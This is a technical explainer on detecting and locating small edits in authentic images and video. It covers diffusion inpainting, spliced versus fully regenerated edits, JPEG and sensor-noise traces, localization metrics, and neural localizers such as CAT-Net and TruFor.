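# Detecting small edits inside authentic images and video

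## What is a localized edit, and how is finding one measured?

A localized edit changes the content of part of an otherwise authentic image or video. For example, someone removes a person or recolours a traffic light and leaves the rest of the picture as the camera recorded it. Image forensics is the study of how to detect such changes from the file itself and, where possible, locate them. The field is older than generative AI, but convincing edits now take less work. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TGIF2* that such edits required Photoshop expertise and much manual work only a few years ago, and that a short text prompt is now enough.

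*SurFITR* (Wang, Pang and Leckie, 2026), a dataset of doctored surveillance frames, gives the example of a cashier removed from behind a register. An investigator checking whether the register was attended would get the wrong answer, even though nearly everything else in the picture is true. The dataset holds more than 137,000 doctored frames, in which a person or object has been removed, replaced or added. *Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026), a study of edits that alter a picture's meaning, describes the changed regions as often small and visually consistent with their surroundings, yet decisive for the picture's meaning.

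Such pictures fall between two simpler cases. An authentic picture shows what the camera recorded, perhaps after resizing or compression, while a wholly synthetic one shows a scene generated entirely by a model. These categories can blur because people also run authentic photographs through AI enhancement that doesn't change their meaning. Mareen and colleagues note that this can trigger detectors of AI-generated images. Whether an AI tool has altered a file is therefore a separate question from whether the picture misleads.

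Forensic methods produce two kinds of output. A whole-image detector gives one score per file. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) defines this score as the probability that an image contains any AI-generated content, without indicating where. A localizer gives a value for every pixel, and a cut-off turns those values into a mask, a map that marks each pixel as edited or authentic. Predicting the mask is called localization. The single score provides most of what people need for a wholly synthetic picture. It is much less useful for the frame with the missing cashier, because a high score could just as well come from a harmless retouch of the ceiling.

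### Ways of making an edit

The oldest method is copying. An editor can cover a person's legs with a stretch of floor copied from the same photograph (copy-move) or paste in a figure from another photograph (splicing).

Inpainting means filling a chosen region with new content that fits its surroundings, and it too predates generative AI. Telea's method works inward from the edge of the hole, filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of nearby known pixels. This works well for scratches but blurs large holes. Patch-based algorithms instead copy small pieces that match the hole's edge from elsewhere in the same picture. Later neural networks, such as LaMa and MAT, are trained on many pictures and fill the hole in a single pass, but like the earlier methods, they don't take written instructions.

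Diffusion inpainting fills in a masked region of a photograph using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Run repeatedly from pure noise, the network produces a new picture. Most diffusion editors work on a compressed version of the image. The user supplies a photograph, a mask over the region to change and a text prompt. An autoencoder (VAE) encodes the photograph into a small grid of numbers. In Stable Diffusion 2, an open model from 2022, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The program adds noise to the grid, and the network removes it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt and by the part of the picture outside the mask. Mareen and colleagues used between 10 and 50 steps for most of their models and between 3 and 6 for a fast version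 of FLUX.1, a newer open family from the company Black Forest Labs. The autoencoder then decodes the whole grid into pixels, so the pixels outside the mask come back close to the originals but not identical.

Many current editors don't need a mask. The user uploads a picture and types the change, and the model infers which region to edit. Even when given a mask, such an editor may follow it only loosely. In the developer-forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a user quoted OpenAI's guide to gpt-image-1, its 2025 image model, which states that the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In another thread, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the problem was a known limitation.

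Police in Westbrook, Maine, ran into the same behaviour in the summer of 2025. An officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of seized drugs, and the department posted the result on Facebook, as Womack reported in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*. The officer wanted only a localized edit and did not intend to deceive anyone, but the app also changed the rest of the photograph, and nobody in the department had noticed. According to the Sun Journal, English text on the packaging had turned into what the department's leaders took for gibberish, and some items were obscured or missing.

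As of December 2026, prominent editors include OpenAI's Images 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3.1 Image. OpenAI says its tools produce 4 billion images a week, counting both new pictures and edits (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). In November, Google moved its Pics app, which takes plain-language commands, to Nano Banana 2.1 (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, 2026). Black Forest Labs also has an editor whose weights anyone can download, and it can confine a change to a box the user draws (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026).

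*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing methods and found that recent models already keep a picture's appearance consistent across a wide range of tasks. The models did worse on instructions that require reasoning, where the best of them, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, reached 56.6% accuracy. That weakness does little to prevent convincing local edits, since an instruction like "remove the cashier" requires hardly any reasoning. Forensic datasets also lag behind the editing tools. Mareen and colleagues took their newest edits from FLUX.1, and Wang and colleagues built their main collection with it, so both sets of results concern a model family that has since gone through two major versions.

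### Spliced and fully regenerated edits

Diffusion inpainting ends with a complete new picture, and the next step in the workflow matters a great deal to forensics. If the software cuts out the masked region and inserts it into the original photograph, the result is a spliced edit: only the pixels of the chosen region change, and the original pixels remain elsewhere. If the software simply saves the model's output, the result is a fully regenerated edit: the model has redrawn every pixel, although the visible content changes only in one region. (A spliced edit need not involve a second photograph, as the older word "splicing" would suggest. The term concerns which pixels changed, whatever the new ones came from.)

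Mareen and colleagues built their dataset around this difference. They produced 271,788 manipulated images from 3,124 authentic photographs, and for several models they saved the output of the same run in both forms, so the two files have the same new content inside the mask. In one example, the prompt was "skis", and a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard, all outside the mask, differ slightly from the original in the fully regenerated version.

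Whether an edit is spliced or fully regenerated depends more on the workflow than on the model, which is why published lists disagree. Pandolfini and colleagues place Stable Diffusion 2 in both categories and list Adobe Firefly among the tools that regenerate fully. Mareen and colleagues, who made their own Firefly images in Photoshop in early 2024, got only spliced ones, with a soft gradient that the program adds along the border. Theirs is the better evidence for that version of the product. Chat-based editors tend toward full regeneration, which Pandolfini and colleagues describe as often the default. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs promises that its newest model leaves everything outside a user's mask "intact". Taken literally, that would mean its masked edits are spliced, but the announcement includes no measurement of the untouched pixels.

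In a spliced edit, the region inside the mask comes from a generator and the rest comes from a camera, so a method can look for where the image statistics change. Full regeneration passes every pixel through the same model, which largely removes that contrast. Mareen and colleagues found that existing localizers could handle spliced images but struggled with regenerated ones, while whole-image detectors could recognise the regenerated images as synthetic but could not locate the edit.

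Full regeneration also makes the word "edited" ambiguous. Every pixel in such a file has a new value, yet the true mask that researchers score against covers only the region whose content they asked the model to change. A localizer that marked the entire frame would therefore score very poorly, even though every pixel it marked had changed.

### JPEG in outline

Much of the history recorded in a photograph comes from its file format, which is usually JPEG. A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and divides each into blocks of 8 × 8 values. It then converts the 64 values in each block into 64 frequency coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average level, and the other 63 give the strength of wave patterns that range from broad gradients to fine texture. Up to this point, the process is almost exactly reversible.

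The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient *c* by a step size *s* and keeps only the nearest whole number, *q* = round(*c*/*s*). The decoder later restores the coefficient as *q* × *s*. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4 and is restored as 40. With a step of 20, a fine-texture coefficient of 6 becomes 0 and is lost. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are usually largest for fine detail, where the eye is least likely to notice the loss.

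After decoding, the coefficients still cluster at multiples of their step sizes, and the blocks still form a fixed grid across the picture. Both are forensic traces, which are statistical patterns that a camera, file format or editing tool leaves behind. Content added from elsewhere has seldom gone through the same rounding on the same grid.

### Scoring a predicted mask

Suppose an image has a million pixels and an edit covers 40,000 of them. A localizer marks 50,000 pixels, of which 30,000 really belong to the edit. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are right, 30,000/50,000 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the edit that the method found, 30,000/40,000 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

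F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the two masks divided by the total area they cover. Here that is 30,000/(50,000 + 40,000 − 30,000) = 0.50. F1 and IoU both run from 0 to 1. For a single mask, either score can be calculated from the other using F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), and F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. Comparing an F1 from one study with an IoU from another can therefore suggest a difference in performance that doesn't exist.

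Plain accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, is close to useless for small edits:

| Predicted mask | Pixel accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | 96% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The localizer above | 97% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything marked | 4% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A fairly good localizer beats an empty mask by one percentage point in accuracy. This gap shrinks as edits get smaller, and edit size varies widely between test sets. In Pandolfini and colleagues' material, edits made with Firefly and FLUX.1 cover 5.5% of the image on average, while those made with four other tools, including LaMa and MAT, cover 56.4%. Even F1 depends somewhat on edit size, because marking the whole image as edited scores 0.72 when the edit covers 56.4% of it.

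F1 also depends on the cut-off that turns pixel values into a mask. Mareen and colleagues fix it at 0.5 for every image, which is closer to real use than choosing the best cut-off afterwards using the true mask. They average F1 only over manipulated images, since authentic images have no edited pixels to find. A localizer that wrongly marks pixels in authentic images as edited can therefore still have a good average, and detecting this fault requires a separate test on authentic images.

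The usual measure for verdicts on whole files is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a method scores a random edited item above a random authentic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three edited images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two authentic ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the edited image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

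Researchers also report F1 for whole files, where it can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues tested MVSSNet, a neural network for finding tampered images, on a set with equal numbers of real and doctored frames. Its AUC was 0.487, which is no better than guessing, yet its F1 was 0.667. A method that labels every frame as doctored gets the same F1, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore worthless here, although it is respectable for the mask in the worked example. Mareen and colleagues chose AUC for their whole-image detectors because they had seen some of them label too many images as fake.

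AUC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. On frames from one of the six surveillance collections in the same test, another network, HiFi-Net, had an AUC of 0.944 and an F1 of 0.000. It usually scored doctored frames higher than real ones, but at its fixed cut-off it caught practically none of the doctored frames.

Anyone who acts on a detector's verdict also needs its false positive rate, the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. Edited pictures are rare in most collections, so even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. For example, if a news agency checks 10,000 pictures of which 10 are edited, a detector that catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about 100 authentic pictures. About ten of every eleven flags would be wrong, even though the detector's AUC would be at least 0.99.

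## Which traces of the camera and the file does an edit disturb?

When a camera takes a photograph, light passes through a colour filter to a sensor, and the camera then calculates the missing colours, reduces noise and usually compresses the result. These steps leave traces across the whole frame, and a spliced edit disrupts them only inside the edited area. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) describes the most classic detection methods as searches for such local disruptions. Their designers work out from the physics of the camera or the arithmetic of the file which pattern an authentic picture should contain, and a program measures where that pattern is missing. Most of these methods don't learn from examples of edits, so a new editing tool doesn't by itself make them obsolete, but they do need a file in which the trace has survived.

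### Sensor noise

The pixels of a sensor are slightly unequal. In the same light, some always read a little high and others a little low, because their size and their silicon vary. This fixed pattern is photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, gives a model of the sensor that simplifies to

I = I₀ + I₀K + noise

Here I is the recorded picture, I₀ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is a grid with one small number for each pixel. A pixel with K = 0.005 always reads half a percent too bright. The last term covers all other errors, most of which change at random from shot to shot. The pattern in K is very weak. By Fridrich's figures, it is typically about 0.7 of a level in a mid-grey area, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even two cameras of the same model have unrelated patterns.

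To estimate K, an examiner runs a denoising filter F over a picture and keeps what the filter removes, W = I − F(I). This residual contains the fixed pattern, random noise and some leftover edges from the scene. One residual is far too noisy to use, so the examiner combines residuals from *d* pictures taken with the same camera, pixel by pixel:

K̂ = (W₁I₁ + … + W_dI_d) / (I₁² + … + I_d²)

Averaging many pictures cancels out the random errors and leaves the fixed pattern. Brighter pictures get more weight because the pattern grows with brightness. Fridrich says as few as 20 ordinary photographs are enough, or about half as many pictures of plain sky. *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006), which introduced this use of PRNU, advised more than 50 pictures and used 300.

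The program then slides a square block across the questioned picture. At each position *b* it correlates the residual with the pattern that should be there:

ρ = corr(I_b K̂_b, W_b)

An untouched block correlates positively with the camera's fingerprint. New content isn't expected to match the fingerprint, so its correlation stays near zero. The output is a map of where the fingerprint is missing.

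Block size limits how small an edit the method can find. Between two unrelated noise patterns, the correlation over *n* pixels averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. That is 0.008 for a block of 128 × 128 pixels and 0.06 for one of 16 × 16. If untouched areas correlate at 0.05, only the larger block can reliably distinguish them from new content. But a large block can miss a small edit. An altered patch of 40 × 40 pixels fills less than a tenth of a 128 × 128 block, and the untouched remainder keeps the block's correlation high. Fridrich recommends blocks of 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 for pictures of several megapixels and discards any marked region with fewer than 64 × 64 pixels. A distant traffic light in a dashcam still could easily be smaller than that.

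Correlation can also be low in unedited areas. Dark areas contain little of the pattern, fully saturated areas contain none, and heavy texture leaves scene detail in the residual that obscures the pattern. Fridrich accounts for this with a predictor, fitted on about ten pictures from the camera, that estimates how strongly an unedited block would correlate given its brightness, saturation and texture. The program marks a block only if an unedited block of that kind would rarely correlate so weakly.

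In their 2006 tests, Lukáš and colleagues made six forgeries and outlined the suspect region in each by hand. The method identified all six, even after JPEG compression at quality 70 out of 100. They also ran an automatic search for suspect regions on 81 unedited photographs. They set aside 17 in which the search had selected areas of pure black or white. The other 64 produced two false alarms, both in heavily textured and partly saturated areas.

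Some edits preserve the PRNU pattern. Fridrich gives the example of recolouring a stain to look like blood, which changes the pixel values but keeps the small differences between neighbouring pixels. Recolouring a traffic light with an ordinary colour adjustment would also leave its PRNU largely in place, but redrawing the lamp with a generator would not.

Modern phones make it harder to match a picture to the phone that took it, because their software adds patterns that all phones of one model share. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the standard score identified only 11.2% of the pictures taken by a given iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1. Subtracting the average score for other phones of the same model and software version raised this to 93.8%. Gains elsewhere were smaller, and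 on one version of the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra the corrected score still identified only 44%. The correction also assumes that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates, and a 5% false positive rate is far too high for casework.

This experiment tested how to identify the camera that took a whole picture. The shared component may be less of a problem when looking for an edit, since generated content should lack it too. An insert from another phone of the same model would be harder to find.

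Whole-picture matching can also produce false matches. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared wholly synthetic pictures with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At the usual threshold, 61% of pictures from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 and all of those from ChatGPT 5 falsely matched phones. Cropping the pictures to their centre removed the false matches. For under-exposed photographs, Flenner and Farid found about one false match in 200, a rate that the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* calls often unacceptable in forensic work.

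Whether PRNU reveals an AI edit should depend on whether the file is spliced or fully regenerated. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that the autoencoder in diffusion inpainting disrupts PRNU across the entire picture, and that putting the original pixels back outside the mask restores it there. They infer that PRNU methods succeed on the regenerated file and fail on the spliced one. That holds for a single comparison over the whole picture, where a large untouched area dominates the score. A block-by-block test should instead succeed on the spliced file, where the pattern stops at the edge of the edit, as the method was designed to detect. It should fail on the regenerated file, where the pattern is missing everywhere and the map shows no contrast. These predictions are based on the mechanism, not on a large test of current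 editors.

The greatest practical obstacle is the need for the camera itself, or enough pictures known to have come from it. Lukáš and colleagues argued that courts would rarely accept a picture of unknown origin anyway. A fixed surveillance camera meets this requirement especially well because investigators can often get to it. Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras*, describe a sensor-noise system that found partly altered regions with 94.2% to 100% accuracy in footage of static scenes and 100% in moving ones. They give the regions' size as 100 to 150 "square pixels", which probably means the length of each side. A photograph from an anonymous social media account usually comes with neither a camera nor reference pictures.

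### Colour filters and local noise

An examiner can check several other traces with only the questioned file. A sensor pixel measures brightness, not colour, so most cameras cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Each pixel then records one colour, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in such a photograph are therefore calculated, and they form a regular pattern.

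In the common Bayer layout, measured and calculated green values alternate like a chessboard. A program can predict every green value as a weighted average of its neighbours and record the error, which is small where the camera did the same calculation and larger where the camera measured the value. Popescu and Farid built a method on this principle in 2005, according to the overview *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020). Later versions estimate the probability that each small area lacks this alternation. In a region pasted from another photograph, the pattern may be misaligned with the rest of the image, or missing if the region was resized. Diffusion editors produce all three colours at every pixel, so their output has no filter mosaic.

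Detecting this trace requires a picture at its original resolution with light compression, because resizing and JPEG rounding blur the small differences between measured and calculated values. For these reasons, Lukáš and colleagues judged that the method would probably not work on three of their six forgeries. Knowing the camera also helps. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) notes that the filter layout depends on the model or manufacturer, so an examiner can look it up without the individual device.

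Resizing also leaves a periodic trace. When an editor enlarges a figure to fit a scene, the software calculates new pixels from old ones at regular intervals, and a similar prediction test can find the repetition. This test applies more to conventional pasted objects than to generated content, which a model can produce at the right size.

Noise level is a cruder clue. Different cameras, settings and editing programs leave different amounts of fine grain, so a program can remove the scene content, measure the remaining variation in small windows and map it. *Enhanced Wavelet Scattering Network for image inpainting detection* (2024) describes one such tool, Noisesniffer, which highlights regions that depart from the consistent noise pattern expected of an authentic picture. Authentic pictures often lack a consistent pattern, however, because noise varies with brightness and a phone may smooth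 a face or a blurred background more than the rest of the frame. Verdoliva warns that noise intensity alone can easily give wrong indications.

However, she finds methods based on noise patterns fairly robust to later processing, and they work better when the examiner has a specific suspicion. The examiner can then select the doubtful region and use the rest of the picture as a reference. Neural networks that learn a camera model's noise pattern extend the same idea.

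### Double JPEG compression

When someone edits a JPEG photograph and saves it as a JPEG again, most of the picture has been compressed twice, as *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) explains. The two rounds of rounding leave a recognisable pattern in the frequency coefficients. The inserted part has often been compressed only once, or was first compressed on a different grid.

Suppose the camera rounded one particular coefficient with a step of 5, and the editing program later rounded it with a step of 3. After the first save, its value in every block is a multiple of 5. The second save divides by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which forensic researchers call a bin:

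| Value after the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Bin in the second save | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Bins 1, 4, 6 and 9 stay empty in untouched areas, and the gaps repeat every five bins. Generated content never went through the first rounding, so its coefficients can have any value. A value of 4 falls in bin 1, for example, and a value of 12 falls in bin 4. If new values spread evenly, about two in five of those outside bin 0 land in a bin that should be empty. (In real files these bins are only nearly empty, because the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers between the two saves.)

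A program does this for many of the 64 coefficients and adds up the evidence for each block. This produces a map with a resolution of 8 × 8 pixels, much finer than PRNU allows. Blocks of clear sky provide little evidence, because nearly all their coefficients fall in bin 0 whether or not they have been edited.

The order of the steps matters. If the first step is 3 and the second is 5, bin 1 collects the values 3 and 6, bin 2 collects 9 and 12, and bin 3 collects only 15. The histogram is uneven, but no bin is empty, so the pattern is harder to see. If the two steps are equal, the second rounding changes almost nothing and no gaps appear. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) lists equal tables and misaligned grids among the more challenging cases, for which researchers have developed separate methods.

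The examiner can read the second set of steps from the file but has to estimate the first. *DocQT* (2026) notes that the pattern depends on the ratio between the two tables, and real devices and programs use many different tables.

A region is suspicious if it lacks the pattern of double compression found in the area around it. Double compression alone is not suspicious, because anyone who brightens a photograph and saves it has compressed the whole picture twice.

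Misaligned block grids offer a related clue. An object copied from another JPEG photograph keeps its old grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks. The old and new grids coincide only if the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of eight pixels, which happens by chance in one of 64 placements. In the other 63, the inserted object has block edges where the surrounding picture has none. Newly generated content has no old grid, so it leaves a gap in the surrounding pattern instead. Enlarging or rotating a pasted object distorts its grid, making the grid harder to recognise.

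Error level analysis is a shortcut that Krawetz popularised in 2007 and many free websites offer. It resaves the questioned picture at a fixed quality and shows how much each area changes. Areas with different compression histories may change by different amounts, but sharp edges and rich textures also show large changes in authentic pictures. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) calls the single-quality version unreliable when the original quality setting is unknown, as it usually is.

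All these methods work best on the first-generation file, the copy that the editing program saved, before anyone has resized it or sent it through a platform. Verdoliva shows one copy-move forgery and one splice that JPEG-based methods located correctly. The methods performed dramatically worse after the images were compressed once more at quality 90 or reduced to 90% of their original size. The file may also change format, for example to JPEG AI, a newer standard that compresses pictures with a neural network. JPEG AI interferes with methods for locating splices, according to earlier work that *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* cites.

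### How these methods do on AI edits

Thomson, McKeown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dataset Diversity for GenAI Image Inpainting Localisation in Digital Forensics*, ran 13 classical algorithms on AI inpainting. The algorithms cover colour-filter traces, noise level, JPEG traces and error level analysis. The researchers made 240 test pictures by editing each of 20 photographs four times with each of three systems: Adobe Photoshop's generative tool, Samsung's Galaxy AI and GLIDE, an early OpenAI diffusion model.

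Across all algorithms and pictures, precision was 13%, recall was 34% and F1 was 0.18. Based on the pixel counts, about 14% of the average picture was edited, so marking every pixel as edited would have given an F1 of about 0.24. Marking none would have been right for 86% of the pixels, while the algorithms were right for 60%.

The methods looked worthless on AI edits in a test whose design put them at a disadvantage. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of web pictures that had already lost many of the traces left by the camera, and GLIDE reduced their resolution further. A bigger problem is that the researchers counted a pixel as edited if its suspicion value was at least as high as in the authentic original, so an untouched pixel whose value hadn't changed became a false alarm. The rule also requires the authentic original, which, as they acknowledge, no examiner has.

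F1 scores were also higher for pictures of people and animals than for objects and scenery. Edit size can explain much of this difference, since the edits covered about 23% of the picture in the "persons" group and 6% in "scenery". The experiment provides stronger evidence that classical tools fail on small web copies than that AI inpainting leaves no trace these tools can find.

Hany Farid, a forensic researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had more success with first-generation files. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), he described edits made with the AI tool in Google's Pixel 9 phone, such as a monster added to a street. Because the phone's own software makes the change, the files lack some of the signs that conventional editing programs leave. Farid made dozens of such pictures and found a persistent artifact that marked the altered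 region. His analysis left out parts of the sky, where the brightness was too uniform to measure. He kept the method secret to preserve its usefulness and gave no error rates, so other examiners cannot apply it or judge how often it fails.

### Copied regions

Copy-move matching searches for two parts of a picture that are too similar to be a coincidence. Fridrich and colleagues published an early method in 2003. A year later, Popescu and Farid used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, to reduce small blocks of pixels to a few numbers each (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

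A picture of a million pixels contains nearly a million overlapping blocks, and checking every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons. The program therefore sorts the blocks by the numbers that describe them, which puts similar ones next to each other, and compares only neighbours. It then checks whether many matching pairs lie the same distance apart in the same direction. Several hundred pairs with the same shift suggest that someone copied a whole area, though a single pair means little. Newer methods match distinctive points, or search for the best match to every pixel, and can detect copies that the editor has rotated or resized.

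An examiner can run a copy-move detector with only the picture. Verdoliva considers these detectors more reliable after compression and resizing than methods based on JPEG traces. They normally mark both the original area and its copy without indicating which is which. Windows in an office block or identical boxes on a shelf can cause false matches.

The larger limitation of copy-move detection is that modern inpainting synthesises new pixels. *Enhanced Wavelet Scattering Network for image inpainting detection* reports that some copy-move methods get decent results on older patch-based filling but cannot handle deep-learning inpainting. If a diffusion model fills the space behind a removed cashier with plausible shelving, there may be no duplicated region to find.

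### Shadows, reflections and perspective

An edit can also disturb the geometry of light and shadow in the scene. Light travels in straight lines, and a camera without lens distortion records straight lines as straight. If one lamp lights a room, a line drawn in the picture through the corner of a table and the matching corner of its shadow must pass through the lamp's position. Lines drawn this way for every other object must meet at the same point, even if it lies far outside the frame. An object whose lines meet elsewhere is lit differently from its surroundings.

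Reflections in a flat mirror follow a similar rule. Lines connecting points on objects to their mirror images are parallel in the room, so they must converge on a single vanishing point in the picture. The parallel edges of a street or building must also converge on a single vanishing point, so an examiner can check whether an inserted car stands on the road at a plausible angle.

An examiner can do these checks without the camera or the first-generation file, and heavy compression does little harm as long as the relevant points remain visible. However, the examiner has to judge which point of a shadow belongs to which point of an object, and a blurred shadow permits a range of lines. The checks can show that objects are inconsistent with each other, but they don't produce a mask of the edited area.

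Lukáš and colleagues note that methods that estimate the direction of light from shading might fail on shiny surfaces, when an inserted object was photographed under similar light, or on a cloudy day without a clear light source. Verdoliva wrote in 2020 that sophisticated manipulations increasingly avoided physical mistakes, and that methods based on digital traces were far more widespread.

A removal is especially hard to detect by measuring shadows, because an absent person has none to measure. An edit can still be detected if the editor overlooks something outside the mask, such as a removed cashier's reflection in a shop window or the original colour of a recoloured traffic light reflected on a wet road.

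## How do neural networks learn to mark the edited region?

Classical methods require a person to know in advance which trace an edit should disturb. A neural localizer instead learns from edited pictures paired with their true masks. A training program compares the network's output with the true mask and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. *Detective SAM* (Lek, Van Schaik and colleagues, 2026) represents the true mask as a grid that holds 1 for every edited pixel and 0 for every other. The network gives each pixel a value *a* between 0 and 1, and pixels above a cut-off, usually 0.5, are marked as edited.

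### Measuring the error

The formula for the error, known as the loss, decides what the network learns to care about. Cross-entropy treats each pixel as a separate yes-or-no question. With *g* = 1 for an edited pixel and *g* = 0 for an authentic one, it is

L = −average of [g log a + (1 − g) log(1 − a)]

An edited pixel with *a* = 0.99 costs 0.01, while one with *a* = 0.01 costs 4.6.

Small edits cause trouble here. Suppose an edit covers 4% of a picture and the network outputs 0.04 for every pixel. It has located nothing, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.17, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere. One remedy is to give edited pixels more weight. Another is focal loss, which shrinks the cost of pixels that the network already gets right, so that the difficult ones dominate. Many designs also add Dice loss, which measures the overlap of the whole mask:

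Dice loss = 1 − 2Σag / (Σa + Σg)

The Dice loss equals 1 − F1 when every *a* is 0 or 1. The network that outputs 0.04 everywhere has a Dice loss of 0.96, close to the worst possible value.

The choice of training pictures matters at least as much. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard training protocol, Protocol-CAT, which combines four collections of conventional manipulations: CASIA v2, Fantastic Reality, IMD2020 and a set of doctored COCO photographs. A localizer trained this way has to recognise diffusion edits without having seen any during training.

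### Local anomalies and JPEG coefficients

Forensic traces are much weaker than the scene, so a network that receives only the picture can easily learn about objects instead of traces. Much of the work since 2019 has tried to give networks an input that makes the traces stand out.

Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan (2019), in *ManTra-Net*, divided the job between two parts of one network. As *DocQT* describes the design, the first part learns to tell 385 types of manipulation apart. Nobody has to draw masks for this stage, because the program that applies a manipulation already knows the answer. The second part looks for places where the resulting features differ from those nearby. It does so with a Z-score,

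Z = (f − μ) / σ

where *f* is the feature's value at a pixel, μ is the average over a window and σ is a standard deviation. A pixel with Z near 0 is typical of its surroundings, and one with Z = 4 stands out. An edit that fills a small window looks normal within it, so the network compares windows of several sizes. This approach can flag an unfamiliar kind of edit, provided that its features differ from the rest of the picture. It has no explicit model of JPEG compression, however.

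*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) presents the extended form of CAT-Net. One branch of the network receives the pixels, and another receives the JPEG coefficients for brightness. Double compression leaves regular gaps in the histogram of these coefficients wherever the picture is untouched. The edited region lacks these gaps, but its location isn't known beforehand, and a histogram of the whole picture mixes edited and untouched areas.

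An ordinary convolutional network is poorly suited to finding the gaps because it slides the same small filter across its input. That works for pixels but not for coefficients, whose meaning depends on their position in the 8 × 8 block. Kwon and colleagues therefore borrowed a representation from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in files. It turns the coefficients into a stack of yes-or-no maps, one for each size of coefficient. The network can learn from these maps how often each value occurs in an area while preserving the area's location. They first trained the compression branch on a simpler task, telling single from double JPEG compression, and then reused its weights when training CAT-Net to draw masks.

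### TruFor, step by step

*TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) combines the image with a learned noise fingerprint and estimates which parts of its output to trust. It is probably the localizer that later studies most often use for comparison.

The fingerprint comes from a network called Noiseprint++. Its 15 layers turn a colour picture into a single map of the same size, in which traces of the camera and of later processing stand out from the scene. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on 24,757 photographs, all authentic, from 1,475 camera models. They put the photographs through 512 combinations of operations such as resizing, compression and changes in lighting, and cut out patches of 64 × 64 pixels. Two patches should get the same fingerprint only if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and a sequence of operations.

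The loss that enforces this is contrastive. If *s* is the squared distance between the fingerprints of two patches, the loss for one patch is

−log [ Σ over matching patches of e^(−s) / Σ over all other patches of e^(−s) ]

With one matching patch at *s* = 1 and two others at *s* = 3, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three were equally far away, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. Training therefore pulls matching patches together and pushes the rest apart. A pasted object has usually been processed differently from its new surroundings, so its fingerprint differs. Unlike PRNU, the method needs neither the camera nor reference pictures from it.

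In the second step, the picture and its fingerprint enter parallel branches of a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image. The branches exchange information at every stage, and a decoder turns the result into an anomaly map. The loss for this step is 0.3 times cross-entropy plus 0.7 times Dice loss, and an edited pixel counts five times as much as an authentic one.

Authentic pictures also contain unusual areas, so a second decoder produces a confidence map. Its training target is the value that the anomaly map gave to the correct answer:

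t = g a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

If the anomaly map gives a pixel 0.9, *t* is 0.9 when the pixel is edited and 0.1 when it is authentic. In the authentic case, the confidence decoder should learn to assign low confidence to areas that look similar.

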